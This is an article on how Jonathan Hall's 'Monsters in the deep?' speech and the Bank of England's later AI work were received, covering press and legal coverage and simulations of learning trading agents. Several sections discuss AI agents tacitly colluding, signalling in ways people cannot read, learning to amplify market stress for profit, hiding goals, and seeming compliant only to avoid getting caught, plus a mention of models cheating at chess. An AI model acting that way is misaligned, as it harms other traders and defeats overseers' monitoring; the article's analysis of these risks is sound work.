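# Reception of Jonathan Hall's "Monsters in the deep?" and the Bank of England's later work on AI

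## What Hall argued and how the speech was reported

Jonathan Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* is a speech about artificial intelligence (AI) and the stability of financial markets. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), gave it at the University of Exeter Business School on 7 May 2024. He warned that if firms one day let neural networks choose and carry out trades, the networks could make markets fragile, collude with one another, or learn to make a crisis worse because doing so is profitable. Journalists and lawyers summarised the speech, and the Bank published its own work on AI over the next two and a half years. There has since been disagreement about whether AI traders would behave as Hall feared and whether monitoring them is a sufficient response.

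### The committee and the speaker

The FPC identifies risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts on them. This macroprudential work differs from that of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which looks at the safety of individual institutions. The committee was set up in 2011, after the government had to bail out banks in the 2008 financial crisis and policymakers concluded that supervising banks one at a time was not enough. It became part of a new system of regulation in 2013.

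According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the committee normally has thirteen members. Six are Bank officials, five are outsiders with experience in financial services, one is the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates market conduct, and one is a non-voting member from the Treasury. The committee can give binding directions to the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority. It can also make recommendations to them, and a regulator that rejects one must publicly explain why.

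Hall joined the committee in September 2020, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Jonathan Hall* page, he has a degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and began his trading and banking career at Credit Suisse Financial Products in 1995. He spent ten years at Goldman Sachs, where he became a partner, and two years as a portfolio manager at the hedge fund Eisler Capital. In 2024 he completed a doctorate in the philosophy of mind. At Exeter he spoke for himself, not for the FPC, the Bank or the FCA, and asked anyone who disagreed with him to get in touch.

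### Val and Flo

Hall judged a financial system's stability by whether it absorbs outside shocks or amplifies them. He described the forces behind amplification as the FPC's enemy. For example, when prices fall, traders who have reached their loss limits sell, which pushes prices down further and causes more traders to reach their limits.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. A network can trade if it takes in market data and outputs orders to buy or sell. Hall used the term "deep trading agent" for a network that selects and executes trading strategies, and he saw no theoretical reason why firms could not build one.

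Hall took two worries from AI research. One is that a network can fail at its task. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a change to a picture of a panda, too small for a person to see, led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny move in prices could flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. An observer would struggle to tell whether the network had made a mistake or had found something real in the prices. The other worry is that a network does exactly what its makers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. The usual example is an imaginary AI with the goal of making paperclips, which ends up using the universe to make them. In markets, traders pursue returns while the public wants stability and efficiency, and an agent that pursues returns hard enough may make markets less stable and efficient.

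Hall explored the consequences with two imaginary agents. One, "Val", trades on value. Its developers train it on past prices and all readable data relevant to asset values, then add limits on risk and losses. Finally, they refine it with human feedback, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two of its proposed answers. Hall noted that a drawback of this last step is that nobody can say afterwards exactly what the network is optimising for.

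In a long calm period, Val outperforms human traders because it takes in more data and adjusts prices faster. Investors move their capital to it, human traders leave, and the process reinforces itself. Hall had seen this happen in trading on economic announcements. Early in his career, he would prepare several possible trades before the US jobs figures came out, then race to send the right one. He thought no sensible person would now expect to make money that way.

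Prices become more accurate as a result, and Hall counted that as a gain. But he argued that a very efficient system may have little slack to absorb a surprise. He borrowed the point from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who measured the health of ecosystems by their balance of efficiency and resilience. Hall expected AI to face the same trade-off, partly because he thought current neural networks were more brittle than people. He also argued that as more money follows one strategy, traders need to borrow more to keep up their returns, which leaves them more exposed to any change in conditions. He compared this with the 1990s and Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. LTCM almost collapsed in 1998, after the Asian and Russian financial crises, and the Federal Reserve coordinated its rescue. Hall said LTCM's earlier success was probably why a bank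 had hired a physicist with no financial experience.

Hall's intuition was that the danger from Val across a whole market is herding, in which many traders hold similar positions and buy or sell together. He accepted that many versions of Val, with different data and time horizons, might make a market as diverse as the present one, and that AI might even add diversity at first. But over the medium term he expected firms to settle on the best design, after which nobody would have a financial reason to back a different one. Each human trader understands only part of the picture, and he suspected that their different limitations help keep markets resilient. The FPC expressed a similar worry about correlated positions in April 2025, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*.

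"Flo" trades mainly on predictions of what other traders are about to do, and much less on what an asset is worth. High-frequency trading programs already do a simple version of this, for example by sending small orders and observing the response. Flo would learn by trial and reward in a market full of other learning agents. When the same players repeat a game many times, the most profitable policy is often to cooperate until another player stops cooperating. Flo and similar agents could therefore develop algorithmic collusion, keeping their profits above the competitive level without being instructed to cooperate, as AI traders did in a simulation that Hall cited. He added that learning agents can develop ways of signalling to one another that people cannot interpret, and can alter what other agents learn.

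Hall's most alarming suggestion was that Flo might discover it profits from sudden shifts in supply and demand, which hurt Val, and would then have a reason to make them larger or more frequent. This incentive could stay hidden until a shock hit. Hall pointed out that human traders already have the same incentive, which the FCA deals with through its rules on market abuse. He supported the suggestion only by argument, whereas he had a simulation for collusion and precedents from markets and image recognition for brittleness.

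### Recommendations and caveats

Hall closed with three recommendations. One, on training, monitoring and control, was that firms should train deep trading agents extensively, test them in closed environments alongside other agents, and tightly limit their risks and losses. Managers should watch constantly for erratic behaviour and keep a kill switch to halt the program at once. The FPC should understand and monitor how any change in the mix of traders affected stability.

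Hall's second recommendation was to align trading algorithms with the regulatory rule book. He drew on a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which described training a network to follow a written "constitution" by having it assess its own output against the text. Regulators or trading venues could require Flo's constitution to include their rules. Hall was not sure this was necessary, since managers are already responsible for their algorithms' conduct, and he expected each firm to need its own method. He also noted that networks can forget earlier training, so managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules. Firms would also need to test whether an agent valued compliance itself or had only learned to avoid getting caught.

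His third recommendation was for new kinds of stress test. Ordinary tests check whether a firm performs well and stays solvent under pressure. Hall wanted testers also to search for inputs that make a network misbehave, since small changes can have abrupt effects, and to look for hidden goals that might lead it to worsen a shock. They would have to repeat the tests because an agent that keeps learning may behave differently after it passes.

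Hall placed the responsibility mainly on trading managers. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex network over a simpler model is responsible for any harm caused by the difference between the two. He wanted regulators, firms and AI safety experts to work together on the wider problem.

Hall's caveats were prominent. He called the analysis "an extended thought experiment" about future systems and said that he saw none of these risks in the market at the time. A survey by the Dutch markets regulator had found that proprietary trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical models rather than neural networks. Hall understood that some firms used deep learning to find trading signals and then put those signals into more predictable algorithms, which he thought was less dangerous. He held to this position in October 2025, when he told a committee of MPs that the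 Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His warning also changed little. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that he spoke in November 2026 of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity.

### Press and legal coverage

Most of the coverage relayed Hall's argument without responding to it, and writers chose very different parts of it. Milliken, writing for the news agency Reuters, led with the most dramatic possibility, that AI strategies might seek to profit from stoking instability, and turned it into an instruction that firms must avoid using them. Milliken included Hall's statements that he spoke for himself and that the concerns were largely hypothetical, but was less careful about the evidence, writing that academic research had shown a risk of agents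 colluding or seeking to fuel instability. Hall had cited a study for the collusion but had inferred the risk of fuelling instability by reasoning about incentives.

Global Trading, a trade publication for trading professionals, ran its article on *Monsters in the deep?* the next day. The article gave equal prominence to instability and to the warning that heads of trading would be held responsible. Several of its quotations concern what managers must understand and control. The headline attributed the warning to the Bank of England, but the article made clear that the views were Hall's own.

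*Unstoppable in a Crisis*, from the currency news site Pound Sterling Live, is the fullest but least reliable press report on Hall's remedies. It opened with his call for testing, under a headline stating that AI trading bots "will" pose risks, although Hall had said he was not claiming that the risks would arise. The report placed the speech in Bristol and quoted Hall as warning of "severe financial disturbances", a phrase absent from the published text. It also reported a worry that AI would trade too fast for people to intervene in a crisis. The published text has no such passage, and Hall's insistence on a kill switch assumes that people can intervene.

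Two legal summaries were calmer. In *Monsters in the deep*, the law firm Ashurst explained Val and Flo to its clients and related the speech to existing rules and guidance. Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation, began with Hall's view that regulators should reduce the dangers of AI while enabling its benefits, then closely followed the wording of his conclusions. The table compares what each of the five accounts included.

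| Element of the speech | Milliken | Global Trading | Pound Sterling Live | Ashurst | Regulation Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall spoke for himself | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The risks lie in the future | Yes | Yes | Only in calling Flo hypothetical | Partly, by noting that firms mostly use simpler methods | Partly, by noting firms' current caution |
| Correlated markets or herding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
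| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Managers' responsibility | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as a duty to understand the model | No |
| Benefits of AI | No | Not from Hall | In passing | No | Yes |
| Training on a "constitution" | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work with AI safety experts | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The reports by Milliken and Global Trading had the clearest caveats but did not mention the constitution or the role Hall wanted for AI safety experts. Pound Sterling Live covered both ideas but left out most of what Hall had said about the limits of his argument. Milliken's Reuters report also omitted herding, in which many agents react alike and can cause instability even if none of them seeks it. A reader who knew the speech only from that report would think the danger came mainly from badly behaved machines.

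Ashurst's lawyers were the only ones of the five to assess how new the speech was. They thought it repeated many themes that regulators had raised before about governance: who approves an AI system, who oversees its use, and whether a firm can monitor its output. They cited the UK regulators' 2022 discussion paper on AI and its 2023 follow-up, guidance from the international body of securities regulators, and the UK regime that makes named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. Their description fits what Hall said about managers, and he noted that conduct rules already covered them. It fits the macroprudential argument less well, because a firm can approve, test and monitor its own agent properly and still add to the danger if its competitors run similar ones. Ashurst's summary did not mention collusion, which also arises between firms.

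Other legal coverage added little. *Monsters in the deep*, by Green, Cant and colleagues, is the Ashurst note reprinted in the compliance publication GRIP, so it is not a second opinion. FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* briefly summarises the two main risks and Hall's conclusions.

Direct replies from trading firms, trade bodies and academics are hard to find, although Hall had asked for them. Global Trading published one from Oliver Blower, chief executive of the financial technology company VoxSmart, who had worked on trading desks at Merrill Lynch and Barclays. Blower agreed that trading desks should proceed with caution but said that investment banks could not ignore AI. He gave the example of the bond market, where a bank could gather its scattered information and apply AI to it to ease long-standing problems with pricing and illiquidity. Hall had not opposed using AI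 to organise information. Blower did not discuss what happens when AI places the trades itself, or when many banks use similar systems.

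## The Committee's position in April 2025

On 9 April 2025, eleven months after Hall's speech, the FPC set out its collective view of AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), part of a series of reports on single topics. Hall was still a member of the committee. The report covered AI across the financial system, not only in trading.

The committee agreed to publish its report on AI at meetings held while markets were falling after the US announced new tariffs. AI takes up six of the 69 paragraphs in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025). Members judged that AI could raise productivity but could also threaten stability, for example if traders took similar positions or many firms depended on a few suppliers. Trading programs that collude or deliberately cause instability appear in the body of the report, but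 not in its executive summary or in the record.

### Banks, suppliers and cyber attacks

In 2025 financial firms mostly used AI for routine work, and the Committee was concerned about what would happen as they gave it more important tasks. It expected more risk from agentic AI, systems that act on their own to reach a given goal. The Committee examined four areas: the core decisions of banks and insurers, financial markets, AI suppliers and cyber attacks. In each, it looked for ways a problem could spread beyond one firm.

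Insurers already used AI widely to set prices and decide whom to cover. Banks were at an earlier stage, though some used established methods to screen and score loan applications. The committee worried that many firms might build on the same open-source components or data. An unnoticed error could then lead all of them to misjudge the same risks and misprice their loans. Several large firms might lose money at once and cut their lending, or a loss of confidence might spread the problems to other firms. The committee compared this with the years before 2008, when lenders collectively mispriced risk and helped fuel a debt bubble. A supervisor can examine one bank's model and find it acceptable without seeing that many other banks share its flaw.

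Dependence on suppliers could cause harm more directly. If many banks run customer services on models from a few companies and one model fails, those banks could be unable to make urgent payments and may have no quick way to switch. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted IT worldwide, including some banking and payment services. A 2023 law lets UK authorities oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on, called critical third parties. The committee thought AI suppliers might eventually qualify, but a year later the government had still not designated any suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

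AI could also make attackers more capable. Criminals could corrupt the data a bank uses to train a model, or trick a customer-facing chatbot into revealing confidential information. If many large firms used models with the same weakness, an attack could spread among them and disrupt payments or markets. The committee expected AI to help defenders too, for example by detecting malicious software, and left open which side would gain more. A taskforce of authorities and firms was already writing scenarios in which attackers use generative AI.

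### Financial markets

On markets, the committee first said that AI could get new information into prices faster, a benefit Hall had also expected. It then warned that a flaw in a model or its data could lead an individual firm to mismeasure its exposures and be unprepared for losses. A model may also perform badly in a shock unlike anything in the past.

The Committee thought the main danger to the financial system as a whole was that AI traders would take similar positions. Firms might use the same few models or data sets, or they might separately arrive at similar designs. Hall had relied mainly on similar designs, and the Committee added shared models and data as a second cause. It also cited work by the International Monetary Fund, which had asked people about the risks of wider use of generative AI in capital markets. Respondents named herding and market concentration most often. Their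 answers show that the worry was common, but they are opinions about the future, not evidence that AI has caused herding.

The committee cited Hall for the argument that a market with widespread autonomous AI trading might process information better than a human one but withstand shocks less well. It explained the harm through fire sales, a version of the selling spiral that Hall had described. If many firms have borrowed to buy the same bonds and the price falls, lenders ask for more collateral, so some firms have to sell and push the price down further. Each firm may be acting sensibly for itself, but none takes account of the combined effect of the sales. If this happens in a core bond market, businesses and households may find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

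Such a fire sale can happen without AI. According to the Bank of England's record of the April meetings, hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds rose from £4 billion at the start of 2024 to £61 billion in March 2025, much of it by a few funds. The committee did not attribute this rise to AI, but similar AI strategies would be more dangerous in a market where traders already borrow this much.

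The committee also saw two ways AI could make markets more stable. Firms could use it to manage risk better, so fewer would have to sell when prices fell. Investment managers could also use it to tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which might make investors' holdings less alike. The committee took the second point from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

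The Committee then said that autonomous models might find weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies and exploit them in ways that trigger or amplify price moves. They might also learn that they profit from stress and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". Hall gave Flo almost the same incentive, but the Committee did not cite him for it. It added that models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or noticing it. It cited no evidence for either danger.

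The passage resembles Flo but may not have come from Hall's speech, since others at the Bank had similar concerns. The committee also cited a 2024 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. In it, she warned that AI models' objectives may be neither clear nor aligned with society's goals, according to Finadium's *BoE’s Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses*.

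### The report and the speech compared

The committee adopted most of Hall's account of the risks but few of his remedies.

| Subject | Hall, May 2024 | FPC, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why traders might act alike | Firms settle on the best design | Similar designs, or shared models and data |
| Profiting from stress | Flo might make shocks larger or more frequent | Models might trigger or amplify price moves |
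| Collusion | Supported by game theory and a simulation | Mentioned as a possibility |
| How AI might help stability | Perhaps more diversity at first | Better risk management and more varied portfolios |
| Training agents on the rule book | A main recommendation | Absent |
| Testing alongside other agents; kill switch | Recommended | Absent |
| Stress tests | Look for misbehaviour and hidden goals | Possible future exercises across the system |
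| Managers' responsibility | Managers answer for harm from complex models | Existing rules on senior managers |
| AI safety experts | Should work with regulators and firms | The FPC would consult the AI Security Institute |

Hall had told trading managers how to train and restrain their agents. The committee mostly described what it would watch and pointed to existing rules on market abuse and senior managers. It recognised that an autonomous model might not follow the market-abuse rules, the problem Hall hoped to reduce by training agents on the rule book, but said only that managers would need to handle this risk.

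The committee did not explain why it left out Hall's proposals. It may have considered the training of agents a matter for firms and the FCA, but that would not explain why it left out tests with several agents, because these tests examine how one firm's agent affects another's.

### What trading firms were doing

In Box A of the report, the committee drew on conversations with market contacts to describe how principal trading firms and systematic hedge funds used AI. Principal trading firms, which include high-frequency traders, trade with their own money. Systematic hedge funds follow strategies built on quantitative models. Both have used statistics for decades and have moved from simple models towards decision trees and neural networks.

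These firms mainly used the models to predict where prices were heading, with further layers to account for risk and for how long the firm wanted to hold the asset. Prediction works best in markets with plenty of good historical data, such as shares and currencies. Firms' experiments suggested that no technique generally beat the others, or even older strategies. Where firms used neural networks, they mostly ran them as rule-based systems with a person involved, though the Committee thought they might adopt networks more widely in the longer term.

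Box A therefore gives some reason to doubt that Hall's scenario was close. He had imagined Val outperforming its rivals until investors moved their money to it, and in 2025 no design had that advantage. These firms also tended to build their own models, so a shared supplier is less likely to cause herding among them. They could still make the same trades if they trained their models on similar data.

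Some firms were experimenting with networks that could trade with little human involvement. Besides predicting prices, such a network must learn when to trade and how much, how to respond to other traders, and how to stay within the law and the firm's risk limits. This takes far more data than prediction alone, and good data is scarce in many markets, so a network may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, such as unusually high volatility. It could lose a lot of money, and its managers might not understand why it had taken its positions. These risks gave firms commercial reasons to be cautious, as Hall had also observed.

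Box A contains no figures on how many firms used each method. For figures on AI use in general, the committee used a survey of 118 firms, which the Bank and the FCA had published in November 2024 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The committee repeated both figures but changed "automated" to "autonomous", which makes those uses sound more advanced than they were. For example, a program that blocks every payment above a certain fraud score is automated but has little autonomy. The 55% also included systems that leave critical or ambiguous decisions to people.

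The survey, which the Bank and the FCA repeated in 2026, provides little evidence about trading. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 firms, and only 31 were investment firms, exchanges, payment companies or other lenders. The percentages also count every use equally, although firms rated 62% of uses as having low importance. The survey is better evidence of dependence on suppliers. About 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. The three leading model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

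### Monitoring before new rules

The committee's policy was to monitor AI before deciding whether to add new measures. It planned to use the AI survey, conversations with market participants, information from supervisors, and market data on volatility and positions. It would also use the AI Consortium, a forum the authorities were setting up to discuss AI with industry. If risks grew, it could add reports of AI-related incidents or exercises that test the whole financial system.

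The committee justified this approach by saying that it did not know how quickly firms would adopt advanced AI or which uses would succeed, so it could not yet say what new rules should require. It also has a duty to support the government's economic policy, and it presented monitoring as a way to help firms adopt AI safely.

The committee said it might adjust its existing work on borrowing by hedge funds and other non-banks if AI made traders' positions much more correlated or led traders to reinforce market swings. It also said the authorities might need a different form of oversight if firms came to rely more on common models or suppliers. It set no threshold in either case.

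The committee recognised that AI is hard to monitor because firms use it inside many processes and its effects may not appear in market data or in measures of firms' financial strength. At the April meetings the committee also noted that authorities did not have timely data covering the whole market, which made it hard to track borrowing and concentrated positions. Better data might reveal herding before a crisis but would not show what a model had learned to do in one, which is partly why Hall had wanted new stress tests.

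By November 2026 the committee was looking more closely at how AI agents at different firms interact, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported.

### How the press and law firms received the report

The most alarming coverage drew on the passage that resembles Flo. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) opened with AI programs "intentionally creating crises" to boost profits. The committee had written that models "might learn" to do this if firms gave them more autonomy. The article later quoted that sentence accurately, but left out the committee's view that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents and hazards, repeated the claim with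 even less context and added a reference to "rogue algorithms".

Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* covered both herding and deliberate disruption. It suggested that firms might converge on similar strategies because a few models, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, dominate AI. The committee had not named either company, and the trading firms in Box A mostly built their own models.

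Other outlets kept closer to the committee's emphasis. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* led with herding and also explained how AI could make fire sales less likely. *AI faces closer scrutiny from Bank of England* (2025), from the legal news service MLex, stressed uncertainty and monitoring.

Law firms wrote calmer summaries, some of which left out the more unusual risks. Osborne Clarke's *Fintech, digital assets, payments and consumer credit* (2025) warned only that traders might inadvertently reduce stability, and Regulation Tomorrow concentrated on the four areas and the monitoring plan. Both closely follow the executive summary, which may explain why neither mentions models that cause stress for profit. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Stability in Focus report* (2025) did include market manipulation, but it presented reliance on a few suppliers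 as a fact, where the committee had mostly described it as a possible development. Linklaters told its clients that more regulation was possible.

Few of these accounts offered an opinion on the committee's approach. In Treasury Today's *Bank of England highlights AI risks* (2025), James Kelly, a former treasurer of a FTSE 100 company, agreed that AI might behave badly and mentioned studies in which language models cheated to win at chess. He wanted firms to be able to audit their AI tools and to prevent tools that give trading advice from communicating with the market. These limits on the tools are closer to Hall's recommendations than to the committee's plan. The clearest criticism was GlobalCapital's headline, *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. MPs made a similar complaint in 2026.

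## Would AI traders herd or collude? The evidence and the doubts

When Hall warned that trading agents might learn to collude, he relied on a simulation by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji. The latest version of their paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (July 2025), shows that simple learning programs can keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent. Hall had no experiment to support his other prediction, that agents would herd. Researchers at the US Federal Reserve and elsewhere have since tested AI models for herding, with mixed results.

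Academic papers that cite Hall's speech are hard to find, and the clearest citation is the FPC's in April 2025. Most researchers seem to have come to these questions independently. Work on collusion among learning programs goes back at least to a 2020 study of pricing software by Calvano and colleagues.

### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues started from a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, a speculator has private information about an asset's value and trades alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and uses it to set the price. If the speculator buys heavily, the total rises and so does the price, which reduces the speculator's profit.

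The three economists put several informed speculators into this market and had them trade over many rounds, with a new asset in each. They added investors who ignore news and trade against the current price, buying when it looks low. They also gave the market maker a reason to avoid holding a large stock of the asset, so it no longer sets prices purely to match the asset's value. Both additions make prices less efficient, and one of the two routes to collusion depends on that inefficiency.

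When several speculators trade the same asset, each one's buying raises the price for the others. If they all trade cautiously, the price stays further from the asset's true value and together they earn more than they would in competition. Dou and colleagues call such an outcome collusive if any one speculator could still earn more for a round, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively.

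They then replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much each possible trade is worth in each situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. Dou and colleagues write the problem that each program has to solve as:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ E[V(s′) | s, x] }

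Here s is the situation, x is the size of the trade, u is this round's profit, s′ is the next situation and ρ is the weight on future profits. After each round the program updates one entry in its table, blending the old estimate with the latest profit and the expected value of the new situation. At first it often trades at random to explore, but over time it increasingly picks the trade with the highest estimate. It has no information about its rivals or how the market works.

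The programs earned collusive profits across a wide range of market conditions. How they did so depended on how much prices revealed about the other programs' past actions.

### Collusion by punishment

When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news, the price shows fairly clearly how aggressively the speculators have traded. In these markets, the programs learned to punish each other for trading too aggressively.

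During the random early rounds, trading hard looks like the best policy. Once all the programs adopt it, they compete their profits away, and their estimates of what hard trading earns fall. They still experiment now and then, and learn that cautious trading earns more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. When they all trade cautiously after such a round, the price again moves moderately, so they continue to trade cautiously. After a large price move, they all go back to trading hard.

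Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. If one program starts trading aggressively, it is likely to push the price past the trigger. The others then go back to trading aggressively, which lowers the first program's profits.

A small example shows why holding back can be worthwhile. Suppose each trader earns 10 a round while all of them cooperate. A trader who defects earns 15 once, but after that the others stop cooperating and everyone earns 6 a round. Let δ be the weight that a trader puts on the next round compared with the present one. Cooperating forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if:

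δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56

If δ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting is worth 21, so the trader defects. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 25 and defecting is worth 24, so the trader cooperates. The punishment in this example is harsher than in the simulation, where the programs punish for a time and then return to cautious trading.

Economists call δ the discount factor, and ρ plays the same role in the equation above. In a footnote to his speech, Hall says that cooperation fails when the discount factor is very high. In standard usage, cooperation fails when the factor is low, because an impatient trader cares little about later punishment. Hall may have meant the discount rate, which rises as the discount factor falls. The slip does not affect his argument.

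### Collusion by over-caution

Punishment stops working when noise trading is heavy or when few investors ignore news, because the programs can then infer too little from the price about what the others did. Even then, the programs earned more than they would have in competition, because of a bias in how they learn.

Suppose a program places a large buy order while the noise traders are also buying. The price jumps, the trade does badly, and the program lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders. It then seldom places them, so it seldom gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If the noise traders are selling instead, the large order does very well and the program repeats it, which brings the inflated estimate back down over later rounds. Because only the low estimates persist, every program ends up trading too cautiously, as a cartel would want its members to do.

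Dou and colleagues call collusion by price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion by over-caution "artificial stupidity". Over-caution is arguably harder for regulators to deal with, because investigators would find no signs of punishment and making prices noisier would not eliminate it.

### What the simulation supports

Collusion harms other traders by making prices less accurate, because speculators who hold back put less of their information into prices. It also reduces liquidity, the ease with which others can trade without moving the price much. Hall, by contrast, had expected Val to make prices more accurate.

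The simulation does not support Hall's more alarming suggestion, that Flo might learn to make shocks larger. The colluding programs under-react to news, and they punish each other by trading as hard as ordinary competitors would. None of them profits from a crisis, because the simulated market has no borrowing, forced selling or crashes. Dou told Fortune (2025) that regulators want to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. His study is mainly about competition and efficiency, while the FPC's main concern is stability.

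### Objections to the study

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of it and its variants in 44 pages, and asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. The two sides are closer on the law than Brown's tone suggests. Dou and colleagues say that competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so existing enforcement doesn't cover what their programs do. They see this as a gap in the law, while Brown's title suggests that he sees nothing unusual to fix.

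Brown's objection is stronger against over-caution than against price triggers. Programs that have wrongly learned to avoid large orders are making the same mistake without cooperating, so "collusion" is an odd word for it. But the objection does little to show that the behaviour is harmless, because other traders lose out in much the same way whatever the cause.

A more serious doubt is whether the results carry over to real markets. Hao Yang, a finance researcher in Lugano, discussed the study at a workshop in 2025. In his slides, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) describes it as a study of how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised, in a game that repeats without end. Real markets may never stay stable for that long. Firms change their programs, new competitors arrive and the economy shifts, and any of these could upset a pattern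 that took many rounds to form. The model also has only a small group of informed speculators. A newcomer with the same information who had not learned to trade with restraint could take some of their profits. Collusion therefore seems more plausible in parts of the market where a few fast firms constantly trade against each other than across the market as a whole.

Q-learning is also much simpler than the neural networks that Hall had in mind, but later research with neural networks gives his worry some support. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Cont and Xiong simulated competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The networks settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. In 2026 other researchers studied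 networks that carry out large orders. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links above-competitive results to the agents' memory, and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for collusive behaviour as well as high profits. High profits alone do not prove that agents are deterring one another from competing, because over-cautious agents can earn them too.

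Collusion is therefore not limited to Q-learning. But all of this evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show that AI traders have colluded in a real market.

Language models may behave differently from Q-learning programs. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as investors in a mutual fund. If many investors withdraw at once, the fund may have to sell assets cheaply, which hurts those who stay, so each investor has to guess what the others will do. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. The language models recognised the structure of the problem but held differing beliefs about it, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict.

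A result for one type of AI may therefore not hold for another. Differing beliefs could make herding less likely, but unpredictable investors create other problems for a fund or a supervisor.

### Experiments on herding

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned, much as Hall had, that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, 2025). That September, two economists in the Federal Reserve system published experimental results that partly conflicted with his warning.

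In a typical herding experiment, each participant receives a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then decides whether to trade. Someone who ignores the clue and copies the others is herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave decisions of this kind to language models. The models made more rational choices than people did, relying mostly on their private information and much less on market trends. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI trading advice could reduce the number of price bubbles caused by herding.

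The result changed when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit. The models could then be led to herd "optimally", following others when this was profitable. For example, if ten earlier traders have all bought, their trades may together be better evidence than a trader's own clue. Hansen and Lee thought that optimal herding could improve market discipline but might still affect financial stability. This result is probably more relevant to Hall's argument, since a trading firm would want its agent to make money.

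In other versions of the experiment, the models showed some human-like biases. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the study at a conference held with the Dallas Fed, stressed that the theory is ambiguous. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, he notes that AI might show less human bias because it is a computer program, or might reflect human bias. He also considers it ambiguous whether herding leads to instability.

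The experiments also test a narrower idea than Hall's. For Hansen and Lee, herding means copying other traders instead of using one's own information. Hall feared that agents would hold similar positions because firms had settled on the same design, which could happen without any copying. A hundred agents that process the same news in the same way could each rely on their own analysis and still sell at the same time. A model that scores well in the Fed's experiment could therefore still contribute to the selling spiral that worried Hall.

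Markets can set good prices even when individual traders are naive, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, points out that this assumes the mistakes are independent, and that agents that share training data or an underlying model may make the same ones. This risk is probably greater for firms that rent a language model from one of a few suppliers than for the trading firms in the FPC's Box A, which mostly built their own.

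### How close are AI traders?

People in the industry mostly think that autonomous trading agents are not close. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders in November 2026 expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders know their markets well, but they also have an obvious interest in believing that agents won't replace them soon.

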